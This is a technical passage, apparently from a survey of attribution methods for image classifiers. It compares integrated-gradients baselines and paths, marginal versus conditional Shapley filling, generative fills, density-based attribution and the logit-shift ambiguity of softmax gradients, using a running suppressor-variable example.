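Other researchers have attributed problems with integrated gradients to the straight path from the baseline to the image. If the baseline is black, the midpoint of that path is a darkened photograph, and a classifier's gradients may be unreliable for images unlike its training data. Several recent methods therefore follow the steps an image generator takes to turn random noise into a picture. They run the generator backwards from the photograph to find the noise image where the path starts.

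Kavak and Wachinger noticed that these methods change two things at once, because the baseline is now noise instead of black and the path is curved instead of straight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also lists baseline and path as separate choices. To study them separately, Kavak and Wachinger write any path as

(1 − t) x' + t x + ξ_t,

where t runs from 0 to 1, and ξ_t is the deviation from the straight line, which is zero at both ends.

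By completeness, the relevances sum to f(x) − f(x'), so the baseline x' determines their total for a given input x. Changing the path from x' to x can only move relevance from some pixels to others, and only when pixels interact. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, as in a linear model, every path gives the same relevances. For f = x1 x2, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (1/2, 1/2), while changing x1 first and then x2 gives (0, 1). A curved path can also give relevance to a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input, if that pixel changes along the way.

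Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, proposed choosing the path by optimal transport, which looks for the way to move one distribution of points onto another, here from noise images to real images, with the least total squared distance. Once a point's start and end are fixed, the best route is a straight line at constant speed. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that the ideal version of the method is just integrated gradients with a particular noise image as the baseline for each photograph. Zhang and colleagues also state that the ideal paths are straight and that their trained generator only approximates them.

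Optimal transport therefore only pairs photographs with noise images. We can calculate this pairing exactly in the running example. If the noise consists of independent standard normal values, the baseline for an input x is Cov(x)^(−1/2) x, which is about (1.79, 1.34) for (3, 2). The relevance is then (1.21, −0.66), so the suppressor still receives some.

The pairing can even make the relevance less accurate. For y = 1, the relevance averaged over e is (0.11, −0.45), whereas a zero baseline gives the correct (1, 0). The paired baseline contains part of the signal, so subtracting the baseline from the input removes that part from the map. The transport uses the full distribution of the inputs, but this distribution doesn't specify which variation is signal.

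### Kavak and Wachinger's tests

Kavak and Wachinger tested baselines and paths on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, 1,480 pictures of cats and dogs, and 1,020 pictures of flowers. They paired each data set with two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, for six combinations in total. They used only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The comparison covers 15 methods and nine metrics. Five metrics test whether a map agrees with how the output responds to changes in the pixels, three test whether the relevance falls on the object, and one tests whether the map changes with the class. The flower pictures have no object outlines, so the three location metrics cover only four combinations.

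One generator was PixelDiT, a flow-matching model with fairly straight paths. The other was an OpenAI diffusion model with more curved paths. Kavak and Wachinger first replaced each curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints. They then shuffled the noise images so that each photograph received another photograph's baseline. Finally, they dropped the generator and used Gaussian noise centred on mid-grey and clipped to the permitted pixel range.

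The deletion scores below are averages over the six combinations, and a lower score means a faster fall in the probability of the class.

| Baseline and path | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph's own noise image, curved path | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Photograph's own noise image, straight line | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Another photograph's noise image, straight line | 0.125 | 0.127 |

A black baseline scored 0.264 and a single image of Gaussian noise scored 0.127, so replacing black with noise accounts for all of the improvement over the black baseline, without any generator. Averaging over 16 Gaussian baselines lowered the score to 0.090, the best of all 15 methods, and ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two.

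Shuffling the baselines improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of generator, data set and classifier. Across all nine metrics, 33 of 96 comparisons significantly favoured the shuffled baselines and seven favoured the photograph's own baseline. This contradicts the idea that a photograph needs its own matching noise image. One possible explanation, based on the linear example, is that the matching image contains part of the signal.

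The evidence against curved paths is more mixed. With the diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in three, but with PixelDiT it was better in ten and worse in 13.

Kavak and Wachinger also call path design "overrated", which somewhat overstates their results. They compared 16 straight lines from different Gaussian baselines with 16 paths from a single Gaussian baseline, along which the pixels changed at different random speeds. The different baselines did better in 40 of 48 comparisons. But the different paths also improved the deletion score considerably, from 0.127 to 0.099, about three quarters of the improvement from the different baselines, which reached 0.090. The different paths barely raised the correlation between relevance and changes in the output (from 0.074 to 0.078), while the different baselines raised it to 0.207.

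*Spectral Integrated Gradients* also found that changing the path helped, mainly when the baseline was poor. Its path, which adds coarse structure before fine detail, raised the score from 0.156 to 0.345 with an all-zero baseline, but only from 0.304 to 0.314 with a blurred one.

Expected gradients with training images had a deletion score of 0.174, much worse than the score with 16 Gaussian baselines. In a linear model, the two methods would give similar maps on average, because the mean colour of photographs is close to mid-grey. The difference must therefore come from nonlinearity in the classifiers or from sampling. Expected gradients used only one random point on each line, while the Gaussian method used 100 intervals.

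### Suppressors still receive relevance

A zero-mean random baseline does not solve the problem of suppressors. In a linear model, the expected relevance of pixel j is w_j x_j, so the running example again gives (3, −2). Averaging over more baselines only brings the result closer to these values. A deep classifier isn't linear, but the same problem can arise wherever it uses one pixel to cancel a distractor in another.

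A map that credits the suppressor, x2, can score better on a deletion test than the correct map. For y = 1 and e = −2, the input is (−1, −2) and the output is 1. The zero-mean baseline gives (−1, 2) on average, which ranks x2 first. Kavak and Wachinger's deletion tests replace pixels with the mean colour of the data, which corresponds to 0 here. Replacing x2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to −1. The correct map, (1, 0), ranks x1 first, and it scores worse because replacing x1 with 0 raises the output to 2.

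## Filling in missing pixels: Shapley values and image generators

Deletion tests remove pixels to check a finished map, but removing pixels can also produce one. Prediction difference analysis removes a pixel, runs the classifier again, and credits the pixel with the change in the output. It needs only the ability to run the classifier, not gradients or root points. But a classifier built for 784 pixels can't run on 783, so the missing pixel has to be replaced, and the choice of replacement is again an assumption about the data.

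A single replacement value, such as black, has the same weaknesses as a single baseline. Most methods therefore draw many replacements from a distribution and average the outputs. Marginal filling draws the missing feature from the data regardless of the other features, while conditional filling draws only values that fit the remaining features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree only when the features are independent.

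### Removing one feature at a time

In the running example, the model computes x1 − x2, and its output for the input (3, 2) is 1. Because the model is linear, only the mean of the replacement values affects the result. Both features have a mean of zero, so marginal filling is equivalent to replacing the missing feature with 0. Without x1 the output is 0 − 2 = −2, so x1 receives 1 − (−2) = 3. Without x2 the output is 3 − 0 = 3, so x2 receives 1 − 3 = −2. The map is (3, −2), the same as with the z-rule.

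Conditional filling replaces a missing feature with its average given the value of the other. For Gaussian features with a mean of zero, this average is the known feature's value times the covariance, divided by the known feature's variance. The covariance is 1, and the variances are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. So the average of x1 given x2 = 2 is (1/1) × 2 = 2, and the average of x2 given x1 = 3 is (1/2) × 3 = 1.5. Without x1 the output is 2 − 2 = 0, so x1 receives 1. Without x2 it is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so x2 receives −0.5.

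The credit for x1 is correct, as it would be for any input. Since x2 equals the distractor e, the replacement for x1 is exactly e, so filling removes the signal and leaves the distractor (2, 2), which is the right root point. The replacement for x2 is less accurate because x1 = 3 mixes y and e. The best guess assigns half to each, which underestimates e in this case.

### The Shapley value

The credits 1 and −0.5 add up to 0.5, although the output is 1. Removing one feature at a time also fails when two features carry the same information, because the output doesn't change when only one is missing, so neither receives credit.

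The Shapley value deals with both problems. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a classifier, it starts from an input with every feature missing and adds the features one by one. Each feature is credited with the change in the output when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. If v(S) is the average output when only the features in the set S are known, feature i receives

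φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. The credits always add up to the output minus the average output.

With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half. The average output with nothing known is 0, and the output with both features known is 1. Marginal filling gives v(x1) = 3 and v(x2) = −2, so

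φ1 = ½ [(3 − 0) + (1 − (−2))] = 3,
φ2 = ½ [(−2 − 0) + (1 − 3)] = −2.

Conditional filling gives v(x1) = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and v(x2) = 2 − 2 = 0, so

φ1 = ½ [(1.5 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1.25,
φ2 = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1.5)] = −0.25.

Conditional filling shrinks the suppressor's share from −2 to −0.25 but doesn't remove it. When x2 is added first, it receives nothing, because x2 alone carries no information about y. When it is added after x1, it lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1, because a high x2 suggests that x1 is high for a reason other than y. Wilming and colleagues likewise found that the suppressor receives credit under both fillings in their two-class problem.

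In terms of y and e, the suppressor's share is −e under marginal filling and (y − e)/4 under conditional filling. Conditional filling cuts the distractor's contribution to a quarter, but it also gives the suppressor a quarter of the signal. For y = 1, averaged over many inputs, marginal filling gives the correct (1, 0) and conditional filling gives (0.75, 0.25). With x1 alone, the best estimate of y is x1/2, which is too small on average when y = 1. Conditional filling credits the suppressor for correcting this estimate.

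Conditional filling can even assign relevance to a feature that the model never uses. On the same data, a model that outputs x1 returns 3 at (3, 2), and adding x2 doesn't change this once x1 is known. But when only x2 is known, the filled-in x1 averages 2, so x2 receives ½ [(2 − 0) + (3 − 3)] = 1 and x1 receives the remaining 2. Marginal filling assigns 3 to x1 and 0 to x2.

### The dispute over the right filling

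The popular SHAP software is based on a 2017 proposal by Lundberg and Lee. They defined SHAP values by conditional filling but approximated it with marginal filling, because conditional filling is difficult to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that marginal filling is the correct choice rather than conditional filling, and that changing the software to follow its definition more closely would make it worse.

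They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number entered into a program. A person's age and income are related, but changing the number in the age field doesn't change the number in the income field. The inputs cause the program's output, however the features are causally related in the world. To find out what one input does, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they usually do, which is marginal filling. In their example, two features, x1 and x2, are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs x1. When both features are 1, conditional filling credits each with 1/4, although x2 has no effect on the model's output.

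Janzing and colleagues also compared the fillings on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity, and marginal filling had much smaller errors. But they measured the errors against the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which makes (3, −2) the correct answer in the running example. Marginal filling computes this same quantity for a linear model, so the experiments illustrate the position but don't support it.

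In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the best case for conditional filling, and the example of the two equal features also supports it. Suppose x1 is a person's sex and x2 is a perfect stand-in for it. A company that wants to hide its use of sex can rewrite the model to use x2 instead, without changing any decisions. Marginal filling then gives sex no credit. Conditional filling gives the same explanation for both versions, because it never runs the model on combinations that don't occur.

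They tried this on census records, with a network that used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalising any change in its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data and was equally accurate. Under marginal filling, sex received zero overall credit in the new network, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for both networks.

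Their second argument is that a neural network or a forest of decision trees may do anything on impossible inputs, because it was never trained on them, whereas a linear model treats every input alike. Frye and colleagues built data sets of 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In one per cent of the points, the first five features read the opposite value, and a detector learned to find these outliers without error. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. Marginal filling failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional filling failed far less often. Marginal filling failed because mixing an ordinary point with hidden value 0 and another with hidden value 1 creates an outlier, which is what the detector was trained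 to find.

Unlike marginal filling, conditional filling needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, and data rarely contain enough cases to estimate it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) analyzed what happens when one averages over the training records that share the known values. With continuous measurements, usually no other record shares even one value with the input. Any one feature then identifies the input, so whichever is added first receives all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. In the running example, the shares are (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise produced such equal shares in a model of diabetes progression. Without the noise, the seven of its ten features that the model ignored still received credit. Averaging over nearby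 records helps, but the credits then depend on how close a record must be to count as nearby.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace missing features with the values of one baseline input. They prove that only this method satisfies a list of axioms, one of which is that features the model does not use receive no relevance. They also prove that, for any input and baseline, some data distribution makes the conditional Shapley values arbitrarily close to the baseline version. In one such distribution, the features are independent, and each takes its baseline value almost always and its value in the input being explained very rarely. Filling in missing pixels with black therefore explains the classifier as if nearly every image were black.

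The dispute is partly about what the explanation is for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) paired each way of filling in missing features with a task that suits it. For a model of loan defaults, they set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is expected, because in a linear model a feature's marginal credit is the change that the test measures.

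For the other task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was sparse, so it tended to use only one gene from a group of correlated ones. Conditional filling spread credit over the group, which recovered more of the 40 genes. But a less sparse model with marginal filling did about as well, and fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

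*Rational Shapley Values (2021)* makes a similar distinction. Marginal filling suits someone who wants to reconstruct the model's decision boundary and accepts impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers, while conditional filling suits someone who wants to understand the system in use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures (2020)* is more critical of both, since conditional filling requires a further model of how the features are related and marginal filling runs the classifier on inputs unlike its training data.

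Dividing the field by purpose makes sense for the loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank's program does. The name "true to the data" fits conditional filling less well. In the gene experiment, the correlated features were mostly worth finding, but in the running example, conditional filling credits x2, which is correlated with x1 and unrelated to y. Both fillings would mislead a scientist who uses the credits to look for features related to y, though the conditional one would be less misleading at this input.

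### Adding a causal model

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the suppressor's remaining share to a well-known phenomenon in causal inference. When two independent causes have a common effect, learning the effect makes the causes dependent. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood sugar rises by 40 with diabetes and by 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, with some noise. Under their formula, a patient with a reading of 120 has about a 74 per cent chance of diabetes after eating 20 units, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance after eating 60. Conditional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against it.

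The effect can also reverse the sign of a real risk factor. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values were mostly negative. Once the blood sugar is known, a high body mass index offers an explanation for it other than diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature under study but imagine setting the already known features by hand, which cuts those features off from their usual causes. In the running example, x1 has two causes, y and x2. If someone sets x1 to 3 by hand, its value gives no information about y or x2. Learning x2 then doesn't change the estimate of y, so x2 receives 0 in both orders. When x1 is added first, the estimate of y rises from 0 to 1.5. When x1 is added after x2, the estimate rises from 0 to 1, because setting x2 to 2 still affects x1. Averaging over the two orders gives credits of (1.25, 0).

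Many papers call marginal filling "interventional", so the word now has two meanings. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the numbers entered into the program, so x2 receives −2, whereas Martin and Haufe intervene on the features in the world, so x2 receives 0. Martin and Haufe also explain the target rather than a model's output, although the two are equal in this example.

The input (−1, −2), which comes from y = 1 and e = −2, shows how much each method depends on the distractor:

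| Method | Input (3, 2) | Input (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal filling, single removal or Shapley | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Conditional filling, single removal | (1, −0.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| Conditional filling, Shapley | (1.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Causal context | (1.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| Correct relevance | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Under conditional filling, the suppressor receives three quarters of the output at the second input. The causal version gives the suppressor no credit, but the credit for x1 still varies with e, and the credits no longer add up to the output.

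A simpler way to exclude suppressors is to look at each feature alone, which gives (1.5, 0) at the first input. Martin and Haufe object that some features are informative only in combination. Their example is the product of two independent features that are 0 or 1. It doesn't quite show this, because each feature is correlated with the product, but it would if the features were −1 or 1.

The causal version requires a graph of what causes what. In tests on 3,000 random linear systems, an algorithm recovered the graph from data, but the particular kind of noise made this possible. Martin and Haufe also assume that no hidden cause affects several features. If the heartbeat e is a hidden cause of both channels rather than the second channel itself, setting x2 by hand gives no information about e, and the credits become (1.5, 0). A causal graph also needs variables with a fixed meaning, but in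 images the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next.

### What a generated fill does to object and background

The three-pixel model for telling a 4 from a 9, x_s − x_g + 0.2 x_b, shows how much the fill can matter in an image. For a clean 4, black replacements give the same map as a black baseline, (1, 0, 0) for stem, gap and border. Suppose the replacements are drawn instead from equal numbers of clean 4s and 9s. The stem is always white and the border always black, so replacing either changes nothing. The gap is black in the 4s and white in the 9s, so replacing it lowers the average output from 1 to ½. The credits are therefore (0, ½, 0). The credit moves from the stem to the gap, as it did with the learned direction, and the uninformative border pixel receives none.

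Marginal and conditional filling agree here because only one pixel varies. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that they nearly determine a single missing pixel, and conditional filling puts back almost the same value. Removing pixels one at a time therefore gives none of them much credit, which is a good reason to remove whole patches. Zintgraf et al. did so in 2017, applying prediction difference analysis to images and sampling each patch's replacements conditional on the surrounding pixels. Chang et al. and Agarwal et al. later used generative models to fill in the missing parts of an image.

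Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a possible suppressor in photographs, and the running example can illustrate this. Let x1 be the brightness of a patch that contains the object, x2 the brightness of the background next to it, and e the lighting, which affects both. Blacking out the object patch removes the lighting along with the object, and the credit of 3 includes both. A generator that continues the background into the patch reproduces the lighting and removes only the object, so the credit is 1. Filling in the background patch works less well, because a bright object patch can result from either a bright object or strong light.

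The generator can also restore the object that was removed. In the bird pictures described earlier, waterbirds always appeared on water. Suppose that a classifier uses only the bird. If the bird is removed, a generator trained on these pictures fills the gap with another waterbird because the background is water. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the bird receives almost no credit. Conditional Shapley values would split the credit equally between the bird and the water, as they did between the two equal features in the example of Janzing and colleagues. This conditional map would be wrong for someone who wants to know whether the classifier depends on the background, and marginal filling would be the better choice. Someone who fears that a developer has hidden a dependence would prefer the conditional map.

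Frye and colleagues computed both kinds of map for a network that recognised black-and-white MNIST digits with 98 per cent accuracy. Marginal filling combined the known pixels of one digit with the remaining pixels of another, which produced scattered fragments of ink. The network could make sensible predictions on such images only when nearly all the pixels were known, but it needed far fewer with conditional filling. The two maps for a digit had the same total, but the conditional map showed the strokes clearly and also marked some important places beside them, while the marginal map was fainter and more spread out.

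The clear strokes that Frye and colleagues cite in favour of conditional filling are weak evidence, as crisp maps were for the z-rule. The network's behaviour when few pixels are known is better evidence, because it shows that marginal filling mostly measured how the network responds to image fragments.

Another approach replaces pixels with other units of explanation. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation (2024)*, which deals with radar images, trains the image generator StyleGAN2 to turn a short code into an image and a second network to recover the code from an image. Chen and colleagues had suggested describing the input by independent underlying factors, because marginal and conditional filling then agree. In the running example, these factors are y and e, and the model outputs y, so y receives 1 and e receives 0 under either filling. This works because we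 know the generative model, but nothing guarantees that the numbers in a learned code are independent or that one of them corresponds to y.

### When the generator is wrong

A learned generator only approximates the conditional distribution, and its errors affect the map without being visible in it. Suppose a generator has learned half of the relation between x1 and x2. At (3, 2) it would replace a missing x1 by 1 and a missing x2 by 0.75. Then v(x1) = 2.25 and v(x2) = −1, and the Shapley values are (2.125, −1.125), exactly halfway between the marginal and the conditional map. A weak generator thus restores much of the suppressor's relevance that conditional filling was meant to remove.

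Frye and colleagues measured such errors. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from it. Another network predicted several possible codes from the known pixels alone, and decoding each one gave a complete digit. As an alternative, they trained a surrogate network to predict the classifier's average output from the known pixels without generating any images.

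They scored each method by the mean squared difference between the classifier's output for the full input and the estimate from the known features. Even a perfect method can't reach zero, because the known features don't determine the output. For one data set, in which ten yes-or-no answers about drug use served to predict the use of LSD, they could find the best possible score by counting cases:

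| Data | Marginal filling | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

A method's own mean squared error is the amount by which its score exceeds the best possible score. On the drug data this is 0.0198 for marginal filling, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate, so the autoencoder eliminated only about half of marginal filling's error. On the digits, the best possible score can't be much above the surrogate's 0.0121, so the autoencoder's own error is about 0.0136 or more. The square root of that is 0.12, a large typical error for a class probability between 0 and 1. The surrogate is more accurate, but it has to be trained again for every classifier, whereas the same generator can be used for all classifiers trained on the same data.

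Better generators make more convincing images, but the credit each pixel receives also depends on how often the generator produces each image. In the three-pixel model, if a generator always completes the stem to a perfect 4, the gap stays black, the output stays at 1, and the gap receives no credit. With a generator that always produces a perfect 9, the gap would receive a credit of 1. The correct credit is ½, which requires the generator to produce 4s and 9s equally often. Judging a generated fill would therefore mean checking these proportions as well as how the images look.

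### Densities instead of fills

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid filling in missing values. They require explanations to rest on the unmodified data, which rules out running the classifier on invented inputs. Their method, DFAX, scores one feature at a time. It estimates how common the feature's value is among the data points that the classifier assigns to the same class as the input, and subtracts how common it is among all other points.

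In the running example, the classifier predicts "positive" when x1 − x2 is above zero, which is when y is above zero. The suppressor x2 is independent of y, so its values are equally common in both classes and it receives a credit of exactly 0. The value x1 = 3 has a density of 0.058 in the positive class and 0.001 in the negative class, so it receives a credit of 0.057. The method excludes the suppressor without a causal graph or a generator.

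The size of the credit is harder to interpret. x1 = 1 would receive 0.23, four times as much as x1 = 3, yet y is positive in only 76 per cent of cases with x1 = 1, compared with 98 per cent of cases with x1 = 3. x1 = 3 receives less credit because it is rare in both classes. The credits also don't add up to the output, and features that matter only in combination receive no credit.

DFAX uses the classifier only for its predictions on the data, so two classifiers that make the same predictions receive the same explanation. If the water and the bird identified the class equally well, DFAX would assign them equal relevance, even for a classifier that doesn't use the water. Li and Ting also suggest replacing the predictions with the true labels to explain the classes themselves. Janzing and Frye disagreed about whether explanations should follow the model or the data, and DFAX follows the data.

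Li and Ting ran a deletion test on ten data sets, replacing deleted values with random ones. DFAX scored 0.32 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.46 for the best of five other methods, 0.52 for SHAP with marginal filling and 0.57 for a random order. On MNIST, DFAX scored 0.16 and SHAP scored 0.48. The test runs the classifier on altered inputs, which Li and Ting accept for evaluating explanations but not for producing them. The MNIST result shows that the method can use densities of single pixels to find pixels on which a digit classifier depends, without changing any pixels.

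## Classifier gradients as slopes of a data density

DFAX estimates densities from the data, outside the classifier. One can also derive a density from the classifier's class scores, and the gradient maps discussed so far are then slopes of that density. This gives an explanation a generative model in a second sense, one that comes from the classifier instead of the explanation rule.

### What softmax leaves open

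Most image classifiers compute one score per class, called a logit, and turn the logits f_1, f_2, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i | x) = exp f_i(x) / (exp f_1(x) + exp f_2(x) + …).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since exp(f_i + g) = exp(g) exp(f_i), the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

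A two-class version of the running example shows the effect. Let the classes be equally common, and let y have a variance of 1 and a mean of 1/2 in the first class and −1/2 in the second. As before, x1 = y + e and x2 = e. The log-odds of the first class are then exactly y, so a classifier with the logits 0.5 (x1 − x2) and −0.5 (x1 − x2) is optimal. The table adds different functions to both logits:

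| Added to both logits | Gradient, first class | Gradient, second class | Probability of first class at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 |
| 0.5 x2 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1) | 0.73 |
| −0.5 x1 | (0, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | 0.73 |

In the second row, the suppressor disappears from the first class's gradient and doubles in the second's. In the third row, the first class's gradient contains only the suppressor. The training loss is the same in every row. Plain gradient descent on a linear softmax classifier never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors, so this part, which the loss does not determine, keeps its random starting value. The constant input shifts that distorted integrated gradients did not affect the plain gradient, but this change does.

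Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19 by adding ten times the summed activation at the upper-left position of the last pooling layer to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer by weighting its channels with their gradients. The map for the logit highlighted the upper-left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Further training would not remove the addition, because no error signal passes through it.

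The maps that Lerma and Lucas computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The gradient of the log-probability is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇f_i − (p_1 ∇f_1 + p_2 ∇f_2 + …),

and g drops out because the probabilities add up to 1. At (3, 2) this gives (0.27, −0.27) for the first class in every row of the table. The drawback is that the gradient vanishes when the network is confident. At log-odds of 10, the factor 0.27 falls to about 0.00005. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows a photograph of an axolotl that the probability map misses for this reason, and another photograph in which the logit map for a tiger cat highlights a boxer dog. Its proposed compromise adds the logit map back in, which also brings back the dependence on g.

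Subtracting one class's map from another's removes g without this loss of size. For maps whose entries add up to the logits, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that adding the same matrix to every class map changes neither the probabilities nor the differences between maps. In the example, the difference between the two gradients is (1, −1) whatever g is, so it is unique, but it is again the filter.

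### Logits as log-densities

If the gradients of logits can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often show recognisable shapes in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret looked for the reason in an older connection between softmax and generative models. Define a joint density of images and classes by

p(x, i) = exp f_i(x) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax. For equally common classes, the density of images within class i is proportional to exp f_i(x), so the logit is the logarithm of that density up to a constant. The constant doesn't depend on x, so the gradient of the logit is the gradient of the log-density, which statisticians call the score. It points towards inputs that are more typical of the class.

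This gives g a meaning. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | i) = log p(i | x) + log p(x) + constant.

Adding g(x) to the logits leaves the first term on the right unchanged and multiplies the implied density of images, p(x), by exp g(x), up to normalisation. The predictions therefore give no information about which images have high implied density. The implied density may not even be a valid one. For example, the logit 0.5 (x1 − x2) implies a density that grows without limit as x1 rises, so its integral is finite only if pixel values are bounded.

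Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that gradients look structured when this implied density happens to be close to the true density of images in each class.

### Score matching on CIFAR-100

To test the hypothesis they needed to move the implied density towards the truth or away from it. Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, fits the slopes of a density and so never needs Z. It minimises

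J = ½ E ‖∇log p_model(x) − ∇log p_data(x)‖²,

where E is the average over the data. Nobody knows the true slope, but integration by parts turns J into

J = E[ sum of second derivatives of log p_model + ½ ‖∇log p_model‖² ] + constant,

which involves only the model. Suppose the data are standard normal and the model's log-density is −a x²/2. Its slope is −a x and its second derivative is −a, so J equals −a + a²/2 plus the constant. The minimum is at a = 1, the correct density.

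The second derivatives of a large network take a lot of computation. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated their sum by adding small random noise to the image and multiplying the average change in the logit by 2/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They also penalised extreme values of this sum, because the model could otherwise put an infinitely narrow spike on every training image. They trained another network to make the sum large, which has the opposite effect and which they call anti-score-matching. A fourth network had only a penalty on the size of its gradients.

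All four were 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To see what density each network implied, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs, used gradient ascent to raise the logit of a class, and labeled the results with an independently trained classifier. The last column gives the share of generated images that this classifier assigned to the intended class.

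| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |

The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, a fault that score matching and the gradient penalty reduced.

The gradient maps followed the same order, with those of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks looking most like the objects and those of the anti-score-matched network being the noisiest. In a deletion test, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the least relevant pixels with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched one worst. They measured accuracy rather than the change in a logit because that change is a log-ratio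 of implied densities and depends on g. In the example, replacing x2 = 2 with 0 raises the first logit from 0.5 to 1.5. If we first add 0.5 x2 to both logits, the same replacement leaves the first logit at 1.5. The probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95 in both cases.

Because some networks might tolerate deleted pixels better than others, Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to delete from the ordinary network's inputs. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks again did best, ahead of the ordinary network's own. Srinivas and Fleuret count this in favour of the hypothesis, but it also means a map can do well on the test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain.

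The results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not separate it from other explanations. The gradient penalty was not designed to fit a density, yet it produced more recognisable images than the score matching used in the main comparison. In a search over 20 settings, the best score-matched network reached 85.64 per cent at an accuracy of 75.37 per cent, but seven settings did worse than ordinary training. The score-matching objective itself includes a gradient penalty, so smoothness could explain much of the improvement.

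In theory, a classifier's smoothness affects how accurate its gradients are. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a tiny, rapid ripple can change slopes drastically. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000 x2) to a loss changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, study the same problem in image generators that follow a classifier's gradient towards a desired class. They construct classifiers whose predicted probabilities approach the true ones while the gradient error grows without bound. For sufficiently smooth classifiers, they prove that a divergence of ε² between predicted and true probabilities limits the mean squared gradient error to roughly dε, where d is the number of inputs. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports matching behaviour on photographs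 of faces. The gradients of an ordinary classifier changed too erratically between generation steps to be useful, while those of a classifier trained to resist small perturbations were stable.

### A perfect density still credits the suppressor

A short derivation for Gaussian classes shows that the gradient would not recover the signal even if perfect training made each logit equal the true log-density of its class.

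Let the classes have means μ1 and μ2 and the same covariance matrix C. Up to a constant, the log-density of class i is −½ (x − μi)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μi), so its score is

C⁻¹ (μi − x).

The difference between the two scores is

C⁻¹ (μ1 − μ2),

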